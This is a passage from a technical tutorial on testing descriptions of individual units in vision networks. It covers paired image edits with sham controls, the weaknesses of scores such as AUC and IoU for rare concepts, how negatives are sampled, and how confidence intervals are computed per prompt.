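The paired difference is $d_i = a_i - a_i'$, where $a_i$ is the activation on original image $i$ and $a_i'$ is the activation on its edited version. With $n$ pairs, the average difference has a standard error of $s_d/\sqrt n$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose a researcher removes the sheep from five photographs and records these activations for a hypothetical unit:

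| Photograph | With sheep | Sheep removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny field | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Field at dusk | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hillside | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Field in fog | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meadow by a road | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The five differences have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standard error of the average is 0.32. If the same ten activations came from ten unrelated photographs, the standard error would be $\sqrt{15/5 + 12.5/5} \approx 2.3$, which is larger than the average difference. Reaching a standard error of 0.32 without pairing would take about 275 photographs of each kind.

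The gain comes from the covariance between the two versions:

$$s_d^2 = s_a^2 + s_{a'}^2 - 2\,\text{cov}(a,a') = 15 + 12.5 - 2\times 13.5 = 0.5$$

Fog and sunshine affect both versions of a scene alike, so they cancel in the subtraction.

A precisely measured difference can still be small. This unit's activation averages 6 even with the sheep removed, so something else in the pictures probably causes most of its response. Researchers should report the remaining activation as well as the drop.

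Pairing also can't cancel the effect of anything else the edit changes along with the sheep. That effect is part of the difference within every pair, so averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it.

### Masking and its side effects

Editing methods differ mainly in what they change by accident.

| Method | Input | Output | What else can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Image and outline of a region | Same image with a flat grey or black patch | New edges and a new colour |
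| Filling in | Image and outline of a region | Same image with invented background in the region | New objects, leftover shadows, more background |
| Replacing the background | Image, outline of the object, new scene | Object in the new scene | Lighting, scale, cut-out edges |
| Instruction-based editing | Image and a sentence | A regenerated version of the whole image | Any part of the picture |
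| Diffusion guided by the unit | Image and access to the network's internals | A version with a higher or lower activation | Anything that affects the activation |

Masking is the simplest method and the least natural. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions soon changed, even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, as though the model were classifying the pattern of squares.

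The colour of the mask can also affect the network's prediction. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), black masks often led a network to classify a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

With transformers, a researcher can avoid this by leaving some image patches out of the input. When Jain and colleagues did so, the transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing.

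### SPIRE's four groups of photographs

Masks can still be useful if the researcher allows for their effects. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that finds and corrects a classifier's reliance on objects that accompany its target. The main example is a tennis-racket detector trained on COCO, where most photographs of rackets also show people.

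SPIRE sorts the photographs into the four cells of a crossed design: both (racket and person), main-only (racket), spurious-only (person) and neither. Adding or removing an object moves a photograph to another cell. For instance, hiding the people in a "both" photograph turns it into a main-only image.

Hiding the people changed the racket prediction in 63 per cent of the "both" photographs, although the racket was still there. Grey boxes covered the people, and the boxes themselves may have caused some of these changes. But the detector also found 86.6 per cent of rackets in unedited photographs with people and only 41.2 per cent in those without. Rackets without players may be smaller or partly hidden, which could explain some of that difference. The two results support each other because neither the boxes nor the differences between photographs can explain both.

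SPIRE then retrains the detector on a more balanced set of images. With 200 photographs split 90, 10, 10 and 90 across the four groups, it adds 80 edited images to each of the two small groups. If it added only racket photographs with the people hidden, every grey box would come with a racket, and the network could learn to use the box as a clue. SPIRE therefore makes sure that only half of the edited images show a racket. Plumb and colleagues measure accuracy only on unedited photographs.

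The same precaution applies to testing a unit. If all the pictures with sheep are untouched and all the pictures without sheep are edited, a unit suppressed by traces of editing will look like a sheep detector.

### Filling in the gap or replacing the background

Inpainting models fill a removed region with plausible background. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses them to remove each object in a driving scene in turn, because this produces a more ordinary-looking picture than a coloured patch, a blur or a pasted cover does.

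Inpainting can also fill the gap with random new objects. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models often do this, and prompts such as "empty" or "background" don't reliably prevent it. Inpainting can leave traces of the old object too. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes pairs in which a removed car's red taillight glare is still visible. One of the tools it compares, ObjectClear, can edit beyond the object's outline to remove shadows, reflections and glare.

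Editing a sheep out of a photo of a field normally adds grass where the sheep was. This helps to identify a unit that responds to the amount of grass, because its activation should rise slightly. But a unit that grass suppresses would become less active, and the researcher could mistake it for a sheep unit.

The way an inpainting model fills in the edited region can also affect the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checks for this by recreating all its edited scenes with a second, very different inpainting model and retesting 19 vision-language models. The main findings held. A researcher could repeat a test of a vision unit in the same way.

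Replacing the background keeps the sheep and changes everything around it. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) uses such edits to test whether segmentation models, which outline objects, rely on the object or its misleading surroundings. But a sunlit sheep pasted into a dim room will look wrong, and the unit may respond to the mismatch. Pasting the sheep into a different pasture as well gives a fair comparison, as in the background experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

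### Removing the named object from Places365 images

An instruction-based editor needs only an image and a written instruction, without an outline of the region to edit. Zaigrajew and colleagues used one, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to check the descriptions that their search method, LINE, produced for units in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. They took validation photographs that strongly activated a unit, had the editor remove whatever the description named, and recorded the activation again.

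Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered a third unit's activation. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also show cases where the editor left the object in the picture or changed unrelated features. For one unit, most of the edits worked, but the activation rose in one picture out of six. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered activations artificially. They recommend inspecting the edits by hand and point out that a failed test could result from either a wrong description or a faulty edit.

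The successful tests are open to similar doubts. A volcano can fill much of a photograph, so removing it may also change the horizon, the colours and the smoke. Choosing photographs that strongly activate the unit adds another bias. Many details in such photographs probably happen to raise the unit's activation, so almost any change is more likely to lower it than to raise it further. Editing randomly chosen photographs of volcanoes would reduce this bias.

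Editors of this type often make accidental changes. *CoCoEdit* (2026) reports that strong editing models often alter objects they should leave alone, such as a pillow. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes edits in which systems built on Qwen-Image-Edit shifted the viewpoint and changed unrelated animals and people.

### Edits guided by the unit

With the other methods, a person decides what to change in the image and then looks at the activation. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) instead push a unit's activation up or down and look at what changes in the image. They call the results neuron counterfactuals.

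1. Take a real photograph, and find the noise and text settings from which Stable Diffusion reproduces it almost exactly.
2. Outline the main object, such as a crab.
3. Adjust the noise and settings over about 20 steps to raise the activation, with a penalty for changing the object.

If $\hat x$ is the original picture, $x$ the new one and $S$ a mask that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the program maximises roughly

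$$a(x) - w\,\lVert S \odot (x-\hat x)\rVert^2$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. To lower the activation, the program maximises $-a(x)$ with the same penalty.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to units that the crowd workers in *Salient ImageNet* had judged to be spurious. Raising the activation of one unit linked to the class "fiddler crab" added sand behind the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing a "prairie chicken" unit had the same effect on dry grass. The animals barely changed, but the network's confidence in the class changed greatly.

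They also tested features from Spurious ImageNet, starting from pictures of other classes. Raising a feature for "great white shark" in a picture of an alligator changed the surface of the water. The network then predicted a shark, although the alligator was still in view and nothing in the picture looked like a shark.

These edits are informative because the program could have changed any part of the background but changed the sand. Like FALCON's contrast images, they can suggest a description but can't serve as its final test.

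The penalty also steers the edit towards the background. Augustin and colleagues measured how much of each unit's response to the edited pictures came from outside the object. The share was 77 to 86 per cent for four spurious units and 31 to 50 per cent for four units that the workers had linked to the object itself. They caution that protecting the object raises this share for both groups. For the hypothetical sheep unit, running the method twice, once protecting the sheep and once protecting the pasture, would test both explanations fairly.

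### Controls for the edit itself

Suppose editing a sheep out of an image lowers a unit's activation from 8 to 4. The missing sheep may be the cause, but the edit might also have removed a fence. The image has also lost its large central object, and the filled-in grass may look slightly artificial. Any of these changes could lower the activation.

Three more edits of the same photograph help separate these explanations. A reconstruction goes through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing, so it shows the effect of regenerating the picture. A sham edit removes an irrelevant object of about the same size from elsewhere in the picture, such as a boulder, so it also includes the effect of filling a gap. The third edit removes only the co-occurring feature, here by replacing the pasture and keeping the sheep. This change is much larger, so it needs its own sham, such as replacing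 the pasture with a different pasture.

These activations for three hypothetical units are invented:

| Version of the photograph | Sheep unit | Pasture unit | Unit sensitive to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reconstruction without an edit | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Boulder removed (sham) | 7.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Sheep removed | 1.4 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Pasture replaced with another pasture (sham) | 7.3 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
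| Pasture replaced with sand | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Removing the sheep halves the third unit's activation, but removing the boulder lowers it nearly as much. The sheep itself therefore accounts for only 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2, compared with 7.5 − 1.4 = 6.1 for the sheep unit. Without the other rows, the halving would look like support for "sheep".

A sham edit should remove a real object, because filling in a patch of plain grass is too easy for the editor. The object shouldn't be a suspected feature, such as the fence. Removing a boulder from the corner doesn't control for the loss of a central object, so it is also worth replacing the sheep with a boulder in the same position. Even a perfect removal takes away the wool along with the sheep, so the test with a wool rug is still needed.

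The effect of reconstruction can be large. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures how much it changes the answers of Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, on 500 pictures. Each score is the average shift in the model's answer probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change).

| When the model explains its answer | Reconstruction only | Object removed |
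|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Before answering | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object clearly had an additional effect, but reconstruction alone produced a shift more than a third as large in the first case and more than half as large in the second. Hidden units may be more or less sensitive than a model's final answers.

An automatic filter in the same work rejects a pair if more than 20 per cent of the pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed pixels lie on the named object. Only 35.5 per cent of the candidate pairs from one dataset and 41.1 per cent from the other passed. Three people judged 60 of the pairs and considered the removal correct in 93.3 per cent of their judgments.

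These thresholds are fairly loose, since a pair can pass with almost half of the changes outside the object or with only part of the object gone. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the outlined region and very little outside it, which suits matched pairs better. Either filter adds to the manipulation check, which establishes what a picture shows but not whether the rest of the scene stayed the same.

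### Changing one factor at a time

Some recent methods edit a numerical representation of the picture. In DiDAE, the method that Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, an encoder such as CLIP first turns the picture into a vector $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and $c_k$ measures how much of concept $k$ the picture contains. The edit moves $c_k$ to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation pictures, $c_k'$:

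$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion model then generates the image for $z'$, using a stored code that preserves details such as pose and layout. The method needs no step-by-step search, so it can be up to 2,000 times faster than methods that need one.

The best edits change only one factor. On a task with lizards and crocodiles, some edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass without changing the lizard, which is the kind of edit the sheep test needs. In synthetic pictures containing several numbers, the method removed one number and left its neighbours intact.

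ImageNet pictures were harder to edit. Edits along a direction labelled "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene, and many left no railway car in the picture. The direction represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. Bender and colleagues suspect the variety of scenes in ImageNet is the cause, but they have not tested this.

They check every edit by running the finished picture through the encoder again. For a classifier that had learned to recognise fireboats by their water jets, the vector arithmetic predicted that 444 edits to the jet would change the decision. Once the diffusion model had drawn the pictures, 109 of the edits changed it, and in 92 of those the jet's coefficient had moved as intended. For another direction, labelled "hertfordshire", the arithmetic predicted 309 changes and 4 occurred.

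This check covers only the intended coefficient, so it can't detect unintended changes to other factors. A researcher could also record the coefficients for sky, fence and sheep, and reject pairs in which these change too much. The encoder may miss some changes, so people would still need to inspect a sample of the pairs.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used paired image edits to test units (sparse-autoencoder features) in a driving model. They turned green traffic lights red, or added stop signs or pedestrians, and kept the car's recorded motion and intended route the same. Cars near red lights are usually slowing down already, so a comparison of ordinary red-light and green-light scenes would mix the effect of the light's colour with the effect of the car's speed. The motion history alone accounted for 24.0 per cent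 of the variation in the features, compared with 14.3 per cent for the image alone.

Several features responded strongly to the edits. To see whether these features affected driving, Gagvani and colleagues amplified them directly and measured braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. They note that imperfect edits may have led them to attribute changes to the wrong features. A sham edit, such as repainting a shop sign of about the same size as the traffic light, would show how much a feature changes when the edit has nothing to do with traffic.

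## Scores, rare concepts and the sampling of negatives

After collecting the control images, a researcher has to turn the unit's activations into a score. An unsuitable score can hide a wrong description even if the test includes images that reveal the error. Biased sampling of the controls, which statisticians call negatives, can also hide a wrong description.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

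In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all published tests of descriptions have the same form. Each test uses two lists with one entry per image. One contains the unit's activations, and the other contains labels, which are 1 for images that match the description and 0 for the rest. A formula compares the lists to give the score.

In their pets example, the test collection has six images, and the unit activates on only the first three.

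| Description | Dog | Cat | Dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating images that match the description, and precision is the share of matching images that activate the unit. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that do both divided by the number that do at least one. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three. Rating a description against a unit's top images alone amounts to measuring recall.

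### Two tests for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Both take a description that fits the unit well, introduce errors into its labels and check whether the score falls.

- **Missing labels:** Each positive label has a 50 per cent chance of becoming 0. If 50 photographs show sheep, about 25 keep their label, as if the description were "sheep facing left".
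- **Extra labels:** Random other images receive positive labels until there are about twice as many as before. "Sheep" then also covers about 50 photographs of other things.

They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which the damage lowered the score by more than 0.001. The units came from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird features and two language models. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, and in simulations with units that matched their descriptions perfectly.

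| Score | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating images that match | 98.66% | 0.00% | Fails |
| Precision | Share of matching images that activate | 45.73% | 99.81% | Fails |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.68% | 99.82% | Passes |
| IoU | Overlap of matching and activating images | 93.62% | 99.81% | Passes |
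| Accuracy | Share of images where label and activity agree | 23.79% | 70.37% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over active and inactive images | 98.65% | 53.67% | Fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over matching and other images | 64.18% | 99.50% | Fails |
| AUC | Chance that an activating image has a higher label than an inactive one | 94.96% | 59.18% | Fails |
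| Inverse AUC | Chance that a matching image has a higher activation than another | 52.81% | 99.99% | Fails |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of activations and labels | 99.41% | 99.92% | Passes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | The same, half on top images and half on random ones | 87.83% | 60.26% | Fails |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.05% | 49.21% | Fails |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same, half on top images and half on random ones | 80.04% | 59.81% | Fails |
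| Cosine similarity | Like correlation, without subtracting the averages | 99.45% | 99.26% | Passes |
| WPMI | Fit to activating images, with a penalty for common descriptions | 95.89% | 58.84% | Unclear |
| MAD | Average activation on matching images minus average on others | 59.81% | 99.34% | Fails |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over levels of recall | 95.61% | 99.46% | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | The same, with activations and labels swapped | 99.15% | 95.58% | Unclear |

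The "inverse AUC" in this table is what CoSy and the earlier sections call AUC, because it treats the labels as the truth and the activations as the prediction. It almost always penalises a description that is too broad but often fails to penalise one that is too narrow. MAD has the same weakness. CoSy's version of MAD also divides by the controls' standard deviation, so the figure of 59.81 per cent may not apply to it exactly.

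A score can pass both tests and still be a poor one. Cosine similarity passed, but it became far worse at identifying the correct descriptions when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-feature units, even though a constant shift doesn't change what a unit detects. Correlation ignores such shifts, and it also did best in a separate comparison on units with known concepts. There the researchers scored every pairing of unit and description and measured how consistently the correct pairings came first. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, inverse AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70.

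### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the failing scores work well when the concept is common. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the images that show its concept, which make up a share $\gamma$ of the collection. Its inverse AUC is 1. If half of the concept's images lose their labels, they join the controls and make up a share $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ of them. They activate the unit as strongly as the targets do, so each comparison with them is a tie and counts as one half. The inverse AUC therefore falls by

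$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

| Share of images with the concept | Fall in inverse AUC | Fall in IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 0.5 |

An ImageNet class makes up 0.1 per cent of the validation photographs, so half of its images can move to the wrong side of the comparison without visibly changing the score. A few near misses among thousands of easy controls have just as little visible effect. IoU excludes images that neither match the concept nor activate the unit, so adding more of them doesn't change it.

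The results on real units fit this explanation. In the missing-labels test, inverse AUC fell for all units in the bird collection, where every concept appears in at least 5 per cent of images, but for only 21 per cent of the output units of an ImageNet transformer.

These percentages depend on the 0.001 threshold. On a similar set of transformer units, a threshold of 0.0001 raised the figure to 78 per cent, and a threshold of 0.01 lowered it to 4 per cent. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently rare concept will produce a fall smaller than any fixed threshold, and a researcher with 50 target images couldn't detect a difference of 0.0001.

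### Missing labels in generated test sets

When the targets come from an image generator, even scores that pass both tests can rely on wrong labels. The test labels an image 1 if the generator made it from the description and 0 otherwise, but some of the control photographs may show what the description names. ImageNet has classes for rams and bighorn sheep, so about 100 of its 50,000 validation photographs show sheep, and a test of the description "sheep" would label all of them 0.

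Suppose a perfect sheep unit is active on every sheep and nothing else. With 50 generated sheep as targets and the validation set as controls, its inverse AUC is 0.999, but its IoU is 50/150 ≈ 0.33 and its correlation is about 0.58. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is why tests with generated images mostly use scores that fail the missing-labels test. Because these scores tolerate missing labels, they can't detect a description that is too narrow.

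They suggest having a second model label every image in the test, including the controls. They also suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. A third option is the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC, which passed both tests in simulations however common or rare the concept was.

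Matched distractors are another remedy. Suppose a unit responds to all pets and the description is "dog". Cats are rare in a random collection, so inverse AUC stays close to 1. If all the controls are cats, it falls to 0.5. The weakness comes more from the choice of controls than from the formula, so inverse AUC is a reasonable score for a small set of controls of one carefully chosen type.

### Pasture is neither broader nor narrower than sheep

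Both tests change labels at random. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories, replacing a concept with its largest subcategory or its smallest supercategory, and found much the same pattern. Inverse AUC fell for 54 per cent of units with subcategories, compared with 52 per cent with random halves.

But sheep and pasture overlap without either being a subcategory of the other, so "sheep" is both too broad and too narrow for a pasture unit. It covers sheep on concrete, which don't activate the unit, and leaves out most pastures, which have no sheep in them but do activate it.

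Oikarinen and colleagues classify descriptions based on spurious correlations as too broad, because some images of the described concept don't activate the unit. By that reasoning, a score that penalises broad descriptions should be lower for these descriptions, but only if the test includes such images. For example, if a unit responds to pasture but is described as responding to sheep, the test must include images of sheep without pasture.

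The next table gives scores for the description "sheep" when it is tested on a hypothetical unit that is active on every image of pasture and on no others. In the first three rows, every generated image of a sheep also shows pasture. None of the random photographs shows a sheep, and 500 of them show pasture.

| Test images | Inverse AUC | Precision | Recall | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
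| 50 sheep in pastures, 50 typewriters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 sheep in pastures, 10,000 random photographs | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 50 sheep in pastures, 50 pastures without sheep | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Crossed design, 50 images in each of four sets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

A real sheep unit would get a perfect score in every row. With typewriters as controls, the pasture unit does too, so no choice of formula helps. Precision is the score that should detect a description that is too broad, but it stays at 1 until the crossed design adds sheep without pasture. (The correlation in the third row has no value because the unit is active on every image.)

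IoU and correlation do fall with random photographs, because 500 of those show pasture and activate the unit. The drop is useful evidence, which inverse AUC barely reflects, but it's ambiguous. A real sheep unit would have exactly the same scores if those 500 photographs contained sheep that the test had labelled 0. The researcher can settle this by looking at the controls that activate the unit.

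### Negatives chosen by their activation

Some tests choose images by how strongly they activate the unit. In top-and-random sampling, half of the images are drawn from those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 images from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. In their extra-labels test, correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of units with whole image collections, but for only 60 per cent with this sampling.

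The random half is too small to reliably detect when a description of a rare concept is too broad. Suppose a concept appears in 0.1 per cent of images and a broader description also covers another 0.1 per cent. The chance that 25 random images include at least one of those extra images is 1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5 per cent. In nearly all other cases, the broader description gets exactly the same score as the correct one. In the simulations at this frequency, the score fell 2.7 per cent of the time. Top-and-random sampling may also explain why the 300 language-model descriptions that Huang and colleagues retested had scored so well before.

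Experiments with people have used an even stronger selection. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two photographs and asked which one activated a unit more strongly. Participants also saw up to nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and often nine that activated it weakly. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs as references and 82 per cent with synthetic images made to activate the unit. Without references, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

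This task includes no description, and the negative is one of the photographs that activate the unit least. Borowski and colleagues chose such extremes to measure how well people could do at best. Two photographs from opposite ends of the activation range usually differ in many ways, so a participant can choose correctly for the wrong reason. For example, someone who believes that a pasture unit detects sheep will still correctly choose a photograph of sheep in a pasture over one of a keyboard.

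Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to 767 units from nine networks. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. The researchers then made the task harder for two networks by choosing the two photographs from less extreme parts of the range, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. The reference images still came from the extremes.

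Even the change to the 99th percentile caused a steep drop in accuracy, and with synthetic references people did little better than chance. Units that were easy to understand in the original task did not reliably stay easy. A good score against easy negatives is therefore a poor predictor of the same unit's score against harder ones.

These harder negatives still differ from matched distractors because the researchers selected them by activation rather than content. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably also show birds, beaks, claws and greenery or sky. A photograph from the 95th percentile may show a bird too. A test that separates feathers from birds needs an image of a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

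*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaces the participants with a program that compares how similar the images are, and the program's scores correlate highly with people's. This makes the task much cheaper, but the program, like people, can succeed for the wrong reason.

### Sampling rare images and correcting for it

Oversampling is useful if the researcher corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, wanted crowd workers to label enough photographs to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and its description. Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs for one description would cost about 600 dollars. A random sample of 180 is affordable, but it has an 84 per cent chance of containing no example of a concept that appears in one photograph in 1,000.

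They therefore use SigLIP's image-text ratings to estimate the labels in advance. Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ its estimated label, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most of the sample comes from a distribution in which an image's chance of selection is proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$, the size of its contribution to the correlation. The remaining 20 per cent is random, so every image has some chance. Each sampled image then gets the weight

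$$\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $p$ is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and $q$ is its actual chance.

Suppose 50 of the 50,000 photographs show sheep, and half of all draws are sheep photographs. Each sheep photograph then has a 1 in 100 chance per draw instead of 1 in 50,000, so its weight is 100/50,000 = 0.002. Each of the others has a weight of about 2. In 180 draws, about 90 sheep photographs contribute 90 × 0.002 = 0.18 to a total weight of about 180, which is 0.1 per cent, their true share. Top-and-random sampling does not apply these weights.

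The workers also make mistakes, an estimated 23 per cent of the time. If every photograph were equally likely to be mislabelled, one worker labelling the whole collection would find about 38 of the 50 sheep and mark about 11,500 other photographs as sheep. The solution was to ask three workers about each image and compute the probability that the concept is present. With a prior probability of 5 per cent, two votes out of three raise the probability to only 15 per cent and three out of three to 66 per cent, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

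Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the evaluation by a factor of about 40, to $2.16 per pair of unit and description. In a study of 100 units from each of two networks, the best description method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2.

This sampling is efficient for estimating a correlation but not for finding near misses. Suppose a photograph of sheep in a pasture and one of an empty pasture both activate a unit three standard deviations above its average. If sheep appear in 0.1 per cent of images, the rescaled label is about 32 for the sheep photograph and −0.03 for the empty pasture. Apart from the 20 per cent of the sample drawn at random, the sheep photograph is 1,000 times as likely to be selected.

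In an earlier version of the work, Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling images in proportion to their squared activation, without using labels. This was less accurate than the SigLIP version but far better than uniform sampling. It would select the two pastures equally often, so it is the better choice for someone who also wants to see what else activates the unit.

### What to report

A corrected correlation on ordinary photographs estimates how well a description predicts the unit in normal use. Matched distractors need a separate score for each type. These AUCs for the hypothetical sheep unit are invented:

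| Control images | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Typewriters and other unrelated prompts | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Wool rugs | 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Goats in a pasture | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Pasture without sheep | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.94 |

The average is 0.93, but a researcher could raise it just by adding another easy type of control. Reporting a separate score for each type prevents this. Sheep without pasture are missing from the table because they are targets, not controls.

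The report should also name the distractor type with the lowest score, because even one rival explanation that the test can't rule out casts doubt on the description. The lowest of several scores is usually low partly by chance. If five types had the same true AUC and each estimate had a standard error of 0.045, the lowest estimate would be about 0.05 too low on average. The researcher can correct this by testing the lowest-scoring type again with new prompts.

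Performance drops sharply in the harder versions of the forced-choice task, which is another reason to report separate scores for distractors at several levels of similarity.

### Prompts as independent samples

Several images from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, just as several pictures of one background provide less than pictures of different backgrounds. This makes confidence intervals easy to get wrong.

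Suppose the pasture row in the table comes from 10 prompts with 5 images each. For every distractor image, the researcher computes the share of target images that activate the unit more strongly. The AUC is the average of these 50 shares. Averaged by prompt, they are:

0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.55, 0.88, 0.94, 0.60, 0.91, 0.85, 0.90

1. The mean of the ten values is 0.84.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.143.
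3. The standard error is 0.143/√10 = 0.045.
4. With ten independent values, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.26, from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom.
5. The interval is 0.84 ± 0.10, or 0.74 to 0.94.

Treating all 50 images as independent would make the interval much too narrow. If the shares vary within each prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation over all 50 is 0.144. The standard error would then be 0.144/√50 = 0.020, and the interval would shrink to 0.80 to 0.88. In this case, the 50 images give only about as much information as 11 independent ones.

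Generating 50 images per prompt instead of 5 would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.045 to about 0.0447. Using 50 prompts with one image each would reduce it to 0.021. For an interval of ±0.05, the researcher would need about 34 prompts with 5 images each.

This calculation treats the target images as fixed. If they come from ten other prompts, whose averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error rises to √(0.045² + 0.10²/10) ≈ 0.055 and the interval widens to about ±0.12. The t distribution is also only a rough fit here, since an AUC can't exceed 1 and two of the prompts are far below the rest. Resampling whole prompts many times and recomputing the AUC can check the interval. The two low prompts are also worth inspecting, because if both produced pictures with a fence, for example, the unit may respond to fences.

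The same principle applies to other kinds of data. Borowski and colleagues calculated their error bars from each participant's average, not from individual answers. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues identified images from brain scans in *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026), and cautioned that their intervals ignore the dependence between scans of the same person. For edited pictures, the independent sample is the original photograph, however many versions the researcher makes of it.

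### Distractors kept out of the search

Distractors that guided the search for a description can't be used in its final test, so the researcher should set some aside before the search starts. All images from the same prompt should go in the same set. If three pictures of a wheelbarrow in a meadow guide the search and two more from the same prompt appear in the test, those two are hardly new test cases.

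The reserved set should include new places and objects as well as new wordings. If the search used only pictures of meadows with wheelbarrows, it might settle on a description that happens to fit them, and pictures of a grassy football pitch or a golf course could still show that the unit responds to grass.
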